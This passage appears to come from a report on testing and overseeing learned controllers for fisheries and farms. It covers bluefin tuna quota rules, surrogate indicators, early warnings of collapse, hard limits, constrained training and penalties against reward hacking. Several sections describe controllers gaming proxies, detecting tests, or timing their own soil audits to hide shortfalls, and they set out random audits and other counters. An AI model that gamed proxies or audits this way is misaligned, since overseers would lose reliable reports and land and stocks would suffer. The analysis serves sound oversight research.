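The scientists ran each rule in 48 models, with 48 random futures per model, for a total of 2,304 simulated futures of 30 years each. The models differ in, for example, how many young fish join the stock, and in some that number shifts after ten years.

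The main status score uses only year 30, so a rule could in principle score well and still leave the stock declining. ICCAT's scientists partly addressed this by also checking the trend in years 31 to 35 for stocks that ended up too small. The safety score ignores the first ten years because some models start with a depleted stock that needs time to recover. A dangerous low in year eight therefore does not lower a rule's safety score unless it lasts beyond year ten.

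The adopted rule combines five series of readings for each area, such as aerial surveys, counts of larvae and catch rates. It averages them over three years into an index J. The eastern quota in tonnes is

(35,032 / J₂₀₁₇) · α · J when J is at least 1

(35,032 / J₂₀₁₇) · α · J² when J is below 1

35,032 is the catch in 2020, J₂₀₁₇ is the index for 2017, and α sets how heavily to fish. When the index is below 1, the squared term reduces both the tonnage and the share of fish taken, as the cautious rule does in the bay.

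The rule then softens any change by taking the square root of the ratio between the new quota and the old one. Suppose J falls from 1 to 0.6 and stays there while α is constant. The formula alone would cut the quota to 36% of its original level. The square root raises that to 60%, and the stability limit raises it to 65%. Three years later the rule cuts the quota again, to 48% of the original, which is still well above 36%. The rule also relies on old readings, since quotas for 2026 to 2028 depend on readings from 2022 to 2024. By 2028, the newest reading is four years old.

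The developers used the simulations to measure the risk of this softening. Peterson, Walter and Butterworth (2022), in *Results, Features, and Interpretations of the Four Remaining BFT MSE Candidate Management*, report that the softening roughly halved the variation in catches and had almost no effect on typical stock size or safety, though stronger softening reduced safety slightly. The tests also showed that, with three-year quotas and a 60% status target, every remaining rule missed the safety requirement if cuts could not exceed 30%. Allowing cuts of up to 35% fixed this.

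Even with simulations, policymakers have to decide how much risk is acceptable. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022), the guide for the final decision, shows that raising the status target from 60% to 70% would lower the average eastern catch over 30 years by 9%, from about 39,400 tonnes a year to 35,800. Setting quotas every two years instead of three would leave that catch almost unchanged, and in the worst 15% of simulated futures the stock would fall below 48% of its target size rather than below 43%. Governments chose the 60% target and three-year quotas, the less cautious option in both cases. The first eastern quota was 40,570 tonnes a year.

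The process took almost a decade from its first meeting in 2013. A similar agreement for Pacific bluefin took ten years of research and negotiation (De Augustinis, 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree*). That stock had fallen to 2.6% of its historical size before recovering under a rebuilding plan. The rule, which countries adopted in September 2026, allows slightly larger catches now but cuts them automatically if the stock declines again. At the same meeting, governments failed to agree on rules for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack tuna.

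### Exceptional circumstances

A tested rule is trustworthy only in conditions similar to those in the tests, so fisheries bodies also agree in advance when to suspend it. ICCAT's scientific committee checks every year for "exceptional circumstances", which include evidence that the stock or fishery is in a state the tests did not consider plausible, readings that are missing or no longer suitable, and catches above the quota. According to ICCAT's *Report of the 2022 Intersessional Meeting of Bluefin Tuna MSE Technical Sub-Group* (2022), an index outside the range of simulated values also counts as exceptional.

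The committee found no exceptional circumstances in 2023 or 2024, but in 2025 its members could not agree. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), a summary page that ChatGPT generated, explains that the combined indices were within range. The dispute concerned a new genetic estimate of the western stock, which is based on how many close relatives appear among sampled fish. The rarer they are, the larger the population must be. Scientists also refitted the models to include the estimate and reran the adopted rule in them, testing it on models that its developers had not used to design it.

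A numerical trigger becomes less sensitive as the tests cover a wider range of futures. Suppose the fish stock in the bay grows by at most 20% a year, slower than in either of the agency's models, and the fleet takes 20% of the fish each year. Surveys have a typical error of 20%, so the agency sets its trigger to fire when a reading is more than 40% below the slow-growth model's prediction. The trigger has about a 60% chance of firing within eight years, by which time the stock has fallen from 500 tonnes to 223. If the agency had also tested an even more pessimistic model, the trigger would fire later still, although the agency might also have chosen a safer rule.

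### A neural network among the candidates

Carruthers (2021), in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, entered the bluefin competition with a candidate management procedure (CMP), or proposed rule, that used a neural network. The network learned to estimate the tonnage of fish aged three or older, and the rule set the quota at a fixed share of that estimate, so the network did not learn quotas by trial and error.

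Carruthers trained one network for each area on simulated futures from the 96 models in use at the time. He took a single year from each of 41,472 futures, with 57 inputs such as the level and trend of each index and recent catches. The typical error was 13% in the east and 18% in the west on about 2,000 futures he had kept out of training. The rule led to larger catches than simpler competing rules in models with productive stocks, and it left more fish in models with unproductive ones.

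However, those 2,000 futures came from the same 96 models. The result shows that the networks hadn't memorised individual futures, but not how they would perform in a new model. Carruthers himself gives an example of this problem. In some of the models, the supply of young fish shifts in year ten of the simulation, and a network trained on them might do badly if the shift came in year twenty. One of the 57 inputs was the year of the simulation, so the networks could have learned to rely on a fixed date for the shift, which a real ocean would not have.

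Carruthers compares the worry to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected that they were being tested and changed how their engines ran. He argues that his networks are different because they estimate only the stock, not which model they are in. He also points out that people tune simple rules by hand until the rules do well in the same models, and asks why it should matter whether the learning happens in a computer or in a developer's brain.

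The adopted rule's developers tripled the weight of three western indices to avoid a steep drop in the typical simulated quota during the 2030s. All three come from fishing boats, and the change cut the weight of the only western index that doesn't, a survey of larvae, from about 23% to 11%. The developers made the change because of a result in the test models, not because of new evidence about which indices are most reliable. This may do no harm, since the rule still passed its tests. The technical group worried in 2022 that developers' knowledge of the models could make scores too optimistic, although its consultant had found no evidence of this.

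Part of the difference is that each network has 2,017 adjustable numbers, which gives it far more ways to fit peculiarities of the models than a formula with a handful of settings. The networks are also harder to inspect than the adopted formula, in which anyone can see that a higher index never lowers the quota. When Carruthers varied the networks' inputs one at a time, the estimate of eastern fish sometimes fell as catches in Moroccan and Portuguese traps rose. There may be a good reason for this, since the two stocks mix, but a fisheries minister would find it hard to explain to the crews who work the traps.

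By late 2022 the network was out of the competition because, according to Peterson and colleagues, it took too long to run and no longer outperformed the remaining rules. Six teams had started with nine rules and borrowed whatever worked from one another, so the simple rules had improved since 2021.

### Stricter tests for learned policies

A better test of a learned policy uses models that were kept out of training. With 48 models, designers could train in 36 and test in the other 12. The 12 should share a feature, such as a shift in the supply of young fish, that none of the 36 have, because 12 models picked at random would closely resemble some of those used in training. Carruthers suggests building new models for testing. ICCAT's scientists already run the top candidate rules through less likely scenarios, which they call robustness tests, but a rule doesn't necessarily have to pass them.

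Held-out models lose their value with use. If designers revise a policy every time it scores badly on the 12 held-out models, they are fitting it to them too, though more slowly. A separate team could keep the models and report the result only once.

Cross-model tests of learned policies still seem to be rare in farming and fisheries. Most researchers change the weather, the soil or the random numbers but keep the same equations. Even these changes can reveal a weakness. The Dutch nitrogen controller, for example, did worse than standard practice on sandy soil. A test in a different crop model would be harder, because two models can differ in how much nitrogen a soil releases as well as how much it starts with.

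Designers can also keep some outcome measures out of the reward, whereas the greenhouse audit added its named parts to the training reward. A fertiliser controller might earn reward for profit while the testers record soil nitrogen after ten simulated seasons. A falling reserve would then be evidence of soil mining that the controller had not been rewarded for hiding. This works only if designers don't use the measure to guide training, since retraining until the soil figure looks good in effect adds it to the reward.

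A tester can also search for the futures in which a policy fails, instead of averaging over a fixed set. In the bay, the tester could lower the stock's maximum growth rate to see when each rule fails. A fixed quota of 125 tonnes eventually empties the bay if maximum growth is below 50% a year. Taking 20% of the fish drives the stock towards zero only if maximum growth is below 25%. The cautious rule never drives the stock towards zero under this growth formula, because the share it takes shrinks along with the stock. These thresholds are more useful to an agency than an average score, because the agency can ask biologists whether growth below 25% is believable. For a neural network, the tester would need a computer search over many features at once, including the timing of bad years and errors in the surveys.

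A simple rule is a good benchmark for all of these tests if it is tuned as carefully as the network. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, for example, a tuned precautionary rule matched the networks on total catch, but the networks would have looked about 9% better against the untuned version. If a network barely beats a well-tuned rule in the models it trained on, an agency has little reason to accept the extra risk that the network will fail elsewhere.

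### Errors that all the models share

None of these tests can detect a mistake that every model contains. Both models of the bay assume that a stock can rebuild from any size. Suppose that below 250 tonnes the real fish are too scattered to breed successfully. In the slow-growth model, the 20% rule leaves 205 tonnes after 30 years, which looks like a poor but stable fishery, but in the real bay that stock would be dying out. Testing more growth rates would not reveal this.

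The 48 bluefin models are also not fully independent, because they share one underlying population model and draw on the same historical data. An outside review checked the computer code for errors, but such a review cannot detect a wrong assumption that everyone accepted. The probabilities also depend on expert judgement. Carruthers describes how the scientists weighted the models by plausibility using the Delphi approach, a structured way of polling experts. An estimated 15% risk of depletion is therefore reliable only if the models cover the right possibilities and the experts weighted them well.

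An error in the readings could make the rule, the tests and the alarm all fail. The technical group rejected two indices because they had not tracked the total stock in the past, but six of the ten in the adopted rule are still based on catch rates from fishing. If those rates stayed high while the fish declined, as happened with northern cod, the quota would stay too high and the index could remain inside its simulated range. The genetic estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on how easily boats find fish. However, it covers only the western stock, and three years after the rule was adopted the scientists still couldn't agree whether it justified intervening.

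## Using early indicators in place of the late outcome

If every test model shares an error, only measurements from the real field or sea can reveal it, and the most important measurements arrive late. Overseers therefore often rely on an early indicator, a quantity they can measure soon after an action and use to predict the late outcome. For example, they might use leaf area in June to predict grain yield in August.

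Medical researchers call such an indicator a surrogate, and they have found that it can mislead badly. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. Less severe errors are common. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome overstate health benefits by more than 40%.

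### What makes an indicator valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. Let W be 1 for fields under a new policy and 0 for the others, S the early indicator and Y the late outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods, explains that S has to predict Y and also capture all of the policy's effect on it. In simplified form, the second requirement is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

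In other words, once an overseer knows a field's indicator, learning which policy managed the field should not change the forecast.

An invented example shows how an early indicator can fail to predict the late outcome. Leaf area is the square metres of leaf above each square metre of ground. Suppose that under past practice, each extra unit of leaf area went with 1.5 more tonnes of grain per hectare. A new policy applies nitrogen late in the season, which adds two units of leaf area but no grain.

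| | Leaf area | Forecast grain (t/ha) | Real grain (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice, ordinary crop | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Past practice, leafy crop | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| New policy | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The forecast gain is 3 t/ha, but the real gain is zero. Leaf area fails Prentice's test because grain yield at a leaf area of 5 depends heavily on which policy produced the leaves. Nobody could have learned this from the old records, in which leaf area predicted grain perfectly.

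The policy can also reduce yield. Suppose the extra leaves add 0.2 t/ha of grain, but the late nitrogen also weakens the stalks, and fallen plants reduce yield by 0.7 t/ha. The policy then increases leaf area, and leaf area increases yield, but the net effect is a loss of 0.5 t/ha. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it in terms of average causal effects, so showing that an indicator causes the outcome does not rule it out.

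*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Higher indicator values must go with equal or better outcomes, the policy must not make low indicator values more likely, and fields under the new policy must do at least as well as other fields with the same indicator value. An overseer can check the second condition early. The late nitrogen violates the third, but checking that condition requires the harvest data that the indicator was supposed to replace.

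*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes two separate questions that cancer researchers ask about an early indicator. The first is whether the indicator predicts the outcome in individual patients, and the second is whether a treatment's effect on the indicator predicts its effect on the outcome. A farmer who wants to forecast this year's harvest needs to answer only the first question, but anyone judging a new policy needs to answer the second, which requires several past policies with known long-term results.

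### Combining several indicators

Few indicators pass Prentice's test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, try to come closer by combining several indicators. They use past records to predict the late outcome from all of the indicators together:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

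Here s is now a list of indicators and x describes conditions before the policy started, such as soil type. The prediction μ is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the average index under the new policy minus the average under the old one. In the simplest linear case it is

estimated effect = γ₁ · ΔS₁ + γ₂ · ΔS₂ + …

where each γ is a slope from the past records and each ΔS is the policy's effect on one indicator.

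In the leaf example, an overseer could also count the ears of wheat, which form before the late nitrogen arrives. Suppose an analysis of the old records using both indicators attributes 0.3 t/ha of yield to each unit of leaf area and 1.2 t/ha to every 100 extra ears per square metre. The late nitrogen adds two units of leaf area but no ears, so the forecast gain falls from 3 t/ha to 0.6 t/ha, which is still wrong but by much less.

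The method depends on three assumptions, where ⊥ means "is independent of":

| Assumption | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (potential values of S and Y), given X | The new policy didn't simply get the better fields |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X | The indicators capture the policy's whole effect |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same indicators mean the same outcome in the old records (one value of P) as in the new trial (the other) |

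Random assignment of fields satisfies the first assumption. Athey and colleagues prove that the data can't test the three assumptions together when the old records omit the policy and the new trial omits the outcome. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, a failure of surrogacy alone could make the true effect any size. Outside knowledge can limit the possible error. If agronomists are sure that a policy can't change yield by more than 0.5 t/ha except through the indicators, and the other two assumptions hold, the estimate is off by at most 0.5 t/ha.

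The index has worked reasonably well for social programmes. Athey and colleagues built it from records in three other places and tested it on a job-training scheme in Riverside, California. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, it gave an estimate close to the real effect on employment over nine years. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine trials in poorer countries that had run for 5 to 20 years. It erred modestly on the cautious side, underestimating positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. However, they found no sign that the error was smaller when the index predicted outcomes more accurately in the old records, so a good fit to past data is only weak evidence that the index will be accurate for a new policy.

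Nobody in those trials was trying to raise the index. A learned controller might be, and that is a much harder test.

### Choosing an indicator for oversight

The leaf example suggests that an indicator is safer for oversight when designers keep it out of the reward, when it lies on the causal path to the outcome, and when the controller has few other ways to move it. If leaf area earns reward, training favors the easiest way to grow leaves, which may be to apply nitrogen late rather than to grow a better crop. If the indicator is only a symptom of a good crop, improving it does not improve the harvest. Even a real cause of yield can mislead if the controller can raise it in an unusual way that has side effects.

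Online platforms have plenty of experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about users' behaviour months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. At Netflix, for instance, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

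The exceptions resemble soil mining. When Facebook removed some of the quality checks from a random group of users' feeds, the group was more active after a month and less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues also describe "metric gaming". For example, a team might learn that activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty, and then send users a notification every seven days. Activity after seven days rises, but it no longer predicts activity after sixty as it did in the old data.

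The 95% figure is probably too optimistic for ecological controllers, because two months is short compared with the life of an aquifer, and engineers who propose a few changes try far fewer odd strategies than a training algorithm does.

Keeping an indicator out of the reward doesn't help much if people then select policies by it. Suppose a team trains 100 policies without using leaf area and keeps those that raise it. Four policies improve the crop, six only add leaves, and 90 do neither. The team therefore keeps ten policies, six of which are useless, even though none was rewarded for adding leaves. An ear count would remove most of the six, but like the held-out fish models, it would lose its value with repeated use.

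A good index can be safe to optimise in some settings. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers a business should target. Policies optimised directly on one to six months of revenue were not detectably better than the status quo, while a surrogate index closely matched the measured effect on revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues add that a policy learned from the index did about as well as one learned from the true outcome, although the test was too small to detect a moderate difference. Choosing whom to target offers much less opportunity for gaming the index than managing a field every week for years.

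*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes shared by the indicator and the outcome can distort the forecast even when the policy affects the outcome only through the indicator. If rich soil increases both leaf area and grain yield, it accounts for part of the 1.5 t/ha of grain associated with each unit of leaf area. If it accounts for half, a policy that adds two units of ordinary leaf area will raise the yield by 1.5 t/ha instead of the forecast 3 t/ha.

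Soil nitrogen is a direct cause of future yields but fails the third condition, since a last-minute dose of fertiliser raises the reading.

### Who decides when to measure

Measurements cost money, so designers may want the controller to decide when they are worthwhile. In *To Measure or Not*, Baja and colleagues trained a controller to do this on simulated Dutch wheat. Each week it chose a nitrogen dose and which readings to buy. Its reward was the grain added that week, minus the cost of fertiliser, trips to the field and readings. It received the weather and the crop's growth stage for free. As a check, the researchers also offered it a random number unrelated to the crop.

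| Reading | Realistic cost (kg of wheat per hectare) | Readings a year when free | Readings a year at realistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Soil moisture | 5 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 26.9 | 0.3 |
| Crop biomass | 25 | 24.2 | 0.2 |
| Random number | 10 | 23.5 | 0.2 |

Once readings cost money, the controller mostly stopped buying the random number and took most of its measurements around flowering, a sensible time to measure a grain crop. The median yield was 7.46 t/ha, compared with 7.86 when readings were free and 7.30 under a fixed schedule. These differences are small compared with the variation between years. Measuring was also easier in the simulation than in a real field, because readings were exact and immediate, while a real soil sample has to go to a laboratory.

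The controller tested the soil's nitrogen about once every three years. This was reasonable given its reward, because a test is worth buying only if it leads to a more profitable dose that season. An overseer wants tests to find out whether the soil is getting poorer. The controller gets no reward for finding that out, so the overseer has to buy those tests separately. Each one costs 20 kg of wheat, less than 0.3% of the harvest.

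A worse problem arises if the controller also schedules the tests people use to judge it. Suppose a field must always hold at least 40 kg/ha of nitrate, and the controller loses reward for every failed test. Testing only in the week after each dose of fertiliser would give it a perfect record, even if the soil were below the minimum for 60% of the season. Training could produce this schedule without anything like an intention to deceive, because other schedules score lower.

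Random audits remove this advantage. If an auditor picks the weeks by lottery, the chance that n tests all miss the problem is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of weeks in which the soil is below the minimum. With f at 60%, one test has a 60% chance of finding the problem and three have a 94% chance. Three tests cost about 0.8% of the harvest. With f at 10%, the auditor needs 22 tests for a 90% chance, which would cost about 6%. Random timing is thus cheap for catching lasting problems and expensive for catching brief ones, which suits slow stocks well.

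If one controller manages 500 fields and is degrading the soil in a tenth of them, testing 30 fields at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one degraded field. The controller must not be able to predict when or where the tests will happen. If auditors come only on dry weekdays, or always take their samples by the gate, the controller can learn to exploit the pattern during training.

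Auditors could also penalize soil mining. If it earns €40 per hectare and they test one field in twenty, the penalty has to exceed €800 per hectare to make it unprofitable on average. But this makes the soil test part of the reward, and training will then favor the least expensive ways to pass it.

Random timing can show whether early indicators can be trusted, but it can't correct a reading that is misleading every week, such as catch per unit effort in a fishery where the remaining fish gather in schools. Nor does it shorten the years needed to detect a change in soil carbon. Sigerson and colleagues warn that platforms tend to stop experiments with very good or very bad early results, so their long-run evidence comes from an unusual selection of experiments. A farm agency could avoid this by choosing a few dozen fields by lottery at the start and following them for ten years, whatever the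 early readings show. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking an indicator.

### Warning signs of a collapse

Some ecologists hope to use a system's fluctuations as early warning of a tipping point, even without knowing what is damaging the system. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down, so its fluctuations last longer and grow larger.

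The bay from the earlier example has a tipping point at a catch of 125 tonnes a year. For any smaller fixed catch, the stock settles at a level B. If a bad year then pushes it slightly off that level, the deviation changes as

next year's deviation = φ · this year's deviation + new disturbances

with φ = 1.5 − B/1000. The size of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/√(1 − φ²).

| Annual catch (t) | Stock settles at (t) | Share of a disturbance left after a year (φ) | Size of fluctuations (unfished bay = 1) |
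|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80 | 800 | 70% | 1.2 |
| 105 | 700 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 120 | 600 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 125 | 500 | 100% | No limit |

An agency that raised the catch slowly could in principle see φ approaching 1 and stop in time, but it would get only one reading a year. The typical error in an estimate of φ from n years of data is √((1 − φ²)/n). With 20 years of perfect counts at a catch of 80 tonnes and another 20 at 120 tonnes, the expected difference in φ is 0.2 and the typical error in that difference is 0.19, so 40 years of data could easily fail to show the change.

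The overfishing controller would give even less warning, because it goes straight to 150 tonnes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that a collapse can come without slowing down when conditions change quickly or a large shock causes it. Controllers may also interfere with the signal. Irrigation software that holds soil moisture steady removes fluctuations from the moisture readings while the aquifer below continues to fall. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that well-meant interventions can make the standard indicators misleading.

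Early indicators have performed poorly in real ecosystems. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes a test by Burthe and colleagues on 126 long-term datasets from seas and fresh water. With rising variance as the signal, 9% of the results were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were misses. These shares sum to 100%, so they appear to exclude cases where the method correctly gave no warning.

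O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included stable cases when they tested several methods on plankton data from nine lakes. They used the data processing most favourable to each method, but most methods did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined data from several species, was right about 71% of the time on yearly data, with a plausible range of 47% to 87%. A machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the stable cases. With rescaled training data, it identified 77% of the stable cases but only 12% of the transitions.

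Honeybee hives should be easier, since a sensor can take their temperature many times a day. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found the expected trends, but they barely separated colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature worked slightly better, though still not well.

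Selection makes published successes of early warning signals look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance. Those records often showed the classic warning pattern anyway. Researchers who study only famous collapses make the same kind of selection. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, also identify classes of systems that always show warning signals and never tip.

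The value of such a weak alarm depends on what people would do without it. Suppose one bay in ten is overfished, and an agency uses an alarm as good as the 92% lake model. Of 100 bays, about 9 of the 10 overfished ones trigger it, but so do 72 of the 90 healthy ones, so an alarm is correct only 11% of the time. Closing a healthy bay for a year loses about 15 tonnes of catch in the long run, because the boats can land most of the spared fish later. Stopping overfishing after five years instead of ten saves about 300 tonnes. Acting on the alarm therefore saves 34 tonnes on average and loses 13. Acting without any alarm would still save 30 tonnes on average and lose 14, so it is already worthwhile and, as Du Plessis and colleagues point out, doesn't need a warning to justify it.

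## Limiting the controller between measurements

When early indicators and alarms are unreliable, an agency can still decide how much damage it would accept before the next trustworthy measurement, and stop the controller from exceeding that amount. To do this, the agency needs a rough idea of how fast damage could build up and how long the measurement will take, but it doesn't need to know the final outcome.

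### Matching the limit to the delay

In the example bay, the stock starts at 500 tonnes and can sustain a catch of 125 tonnes a year. Suppose the agency wants to keep at least 400 tonnes, because the stock could rebuild from that level in one year without fishing. A fixed catch of 140 tonnes a year leaves 421 tonnes after five years, so it is safe if the agency learns the true stock by then. After ten years it leaves only 309 tonnes. If the agency has to wait ten years to learn the stock, a catch of 130 tonnes a year is safe, because it leaves 446 tonnes.

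The next table gives the largest fixed catch, in whole tonnes, that keeps the stock above 400 tonnes.

| Years until the true stock is known | Largest safe catch (t/year) | Stock at that point (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 143 | 405 |
| 10 | 133 | 410 |
| 20 | 128 | 426 |

The agency can estimate these limits without a simulation. It can accept a loss of 100 tonnes of fish, so the catch can exceed the sustainable level by at most 20 tonnes a year over five years, 10 over ten years, or 5 over twenty. The margins in the table are slightly smaller, at 18, 8 and 3 tonnes, because the stock grows less as it shrinks. Doubling the delay between measurements therefore cuts the margin by more than half.

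The delay should include the time it takes to change the quota. If a survey finds the problem in year five but negotiations keep the catch at 143 tonnes until the end of year seven, the stock falls to about 357 tonnes.

The limit must also be lower if the agency has overestimated the stock or its growth rate. If the bay holds 450 tonnes at the start, the ten-year limit is 127 tonnes instead of 133. If the stock grows by at most 30% a year instead of 50%, the five-year limit is 94 tonnes. The agency should therefore set the limit using the most pessimistic assumptions its scientists find believable.

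Caution loses fairly little catch in a fishery. Suppose the bay could sustain 150 tonnes a year, and the agency holds the catch at 133 for ten years. The boats miss 170 tonnes, but the stock ends up 132 tonnes larger, and they can catch most of those fish later. Caution loses more in a wheat field, because nobody can later harvest grain that failed to grow.

### Hard limits on actions

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to cut off any action that exceeds it, whatever the policy recommends. In the irrigation controller *Mímir*, for example, separate software limits the language model's daily proposal to

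I_max = max(0, FC − S − P)

FC is the most water the root zone can hold, S is the water already there, and P is the useful rain in the forecast. If the root zone can hold 120 mm, contains 95 mm and is forecast to receive 10 mm of useful rain, the limit is 15 mm, and the software reduces a proposed irrigation of 30 mm to 15 mm. The language model cannot change this software or the fallback system on the irrigation device. The limit can't stop the crop from drying out if the forecast rain never comes.

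A limit on each action may still allow a ruinous total. The boats in the bay empty it of fish without ever landing more than 150 tonnes in a year. A slow stock therefore needs a limit on the total catch between measurements, such as 715 tonnes over five years. The agency would still need an annual limit, because taking 150 tonnes in each of the first four years would push the stock below 400 tonnes before the total catch reached 715.

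Designers can also block risky actions during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "shield" that calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In a small grid world with lava, shielded controllers earned high rewards early in training and rarely broke the safety rule. A controller without a shield also earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training. The shield needs a model to calculate the risks, so in a fishery, any error in the stock model would carry over into those calculations.

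### Constraints during training

If a controller learns with a limit in place, it can look for a policy that works well within it. The standard formulation is

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total harm and d is the amount of harm the designers will accept. The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on harm, so that the controller receives r − λ · c at each step, where c is that step's harm. After every few episodes, the training algorithm updates the price:

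λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty on harm rises while harm exceeds the budget and falls once harm is below it, so designers don't have to guess what penalty will keep harm within the budget.

Liu and colleagues used this method for the lettuce greenhouse. They measured harm as time spent outside the set climate ranges, weighted by how far outside the air was. They set d to 0.7 and α to 0.01, and started λ at 1. A policy with a harm score of 0.858, the average for their unconstrained controller, would raise λ to about 1.0016 at the next update.

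Adding the constraint alone reduced the harm score by 19% and profit by 6.3%. Liu and colleagues' complete method raised profit by 2.9%, but it also gave the controller a different kind of neural network and information about the time of day, which the comparison controller lacked. The 6.3% loss is therefore the better estimate of how the constraint affects profit.

The constraint applies to an average, so individual seasons can exceed the budget. Two of the four constrained versions also averaged slightly more than 0.7. As printed, the formula for J_c discounts harm by 2% every half-hour, so a violation one week into the crop would count for about a tenth of 1% of its full weight. The reported totals are so close to 0.7 that the training probably didn't use this discount. But the discount would matter more for a slow stock such as soil or groundwater, because a constraint using the printed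 formula would leave out nearly all the damage.

Lagrangian training also needs a good prediction of whether a policy will break the limit. The Dutch wheat controllers met their limits on the number and timing of doses but not their limits on nitrogen efficiency and surplus, which nobody can calculate until harvest. Baja and colleagues found it more effective to put efficiency and surplus in the reward.

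These constraints limit harm only in the simulator. If simulated fish breed faster than real ones, a policy can satisfy them in every training episode and still empty the real bay of fish. A constraint in training therefore can't replace a hard limit on the real quota.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to penalise a controller for creating situations that rarely occur under existing management. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each state and action occurs under the new policy, μ_π(s, a), and under the existing or base policy, μ_base(s, a). Their training objective is

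J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

where R̃ is the proxy reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the bay's stock is below 400 tonnes in 10% of years under the existing managers and in 40% under the new policy. Counting only whether the stock is above or below 400 tonnes, χ² is 0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9 − 1, or 1. If the existing managers let the stock fall that low in only 1% of years, χ² is about 15. If they never did, it is infinite.

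The theoretically recommended penalty weight is λ = σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. The penalty is therefore heavier when the correlation is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward must improve if the proxy improves by more than √(1 − r²) · √χ² standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, that threshold is 0.6 standard deviations. The guarantee does not cover policies that enter situations the base policy never produces.

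The table shows the median true reward in four of their simulated environments. The traffic and glucose values are in thousands. Higher numbers are better, so negative numbers closer to zero are better.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | Penalty on unusual actions only | Penalty on unusual states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
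| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising unusual states and actions improved on the base policy in all four environments. In the tomato world it even did better than training on the true reward, which presumably hadn't found the best policy. In traffic and glucose, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, because the penalty keeps the controller close to a trusted policy and the best policies were very different from existing practice.

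These results are probably better than an agency could expect. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights and reported the one with the highest true reward. A fishery could choose a weight this way only by waiting for the true outcome. The formula for λ avoids the search, but estimating r requires years of records that include both the proxy and the true outcome.

Even with the penalty, some policies in Liu and colleagues' *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* entered situations that the base policy never did. The penalty relies on a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and the original method trained that network too little. Training it more reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the worst true reward consistent with its known correlation with the proxy. These policies did better in worst-case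 tests and stayed competitive on the actual true reward.

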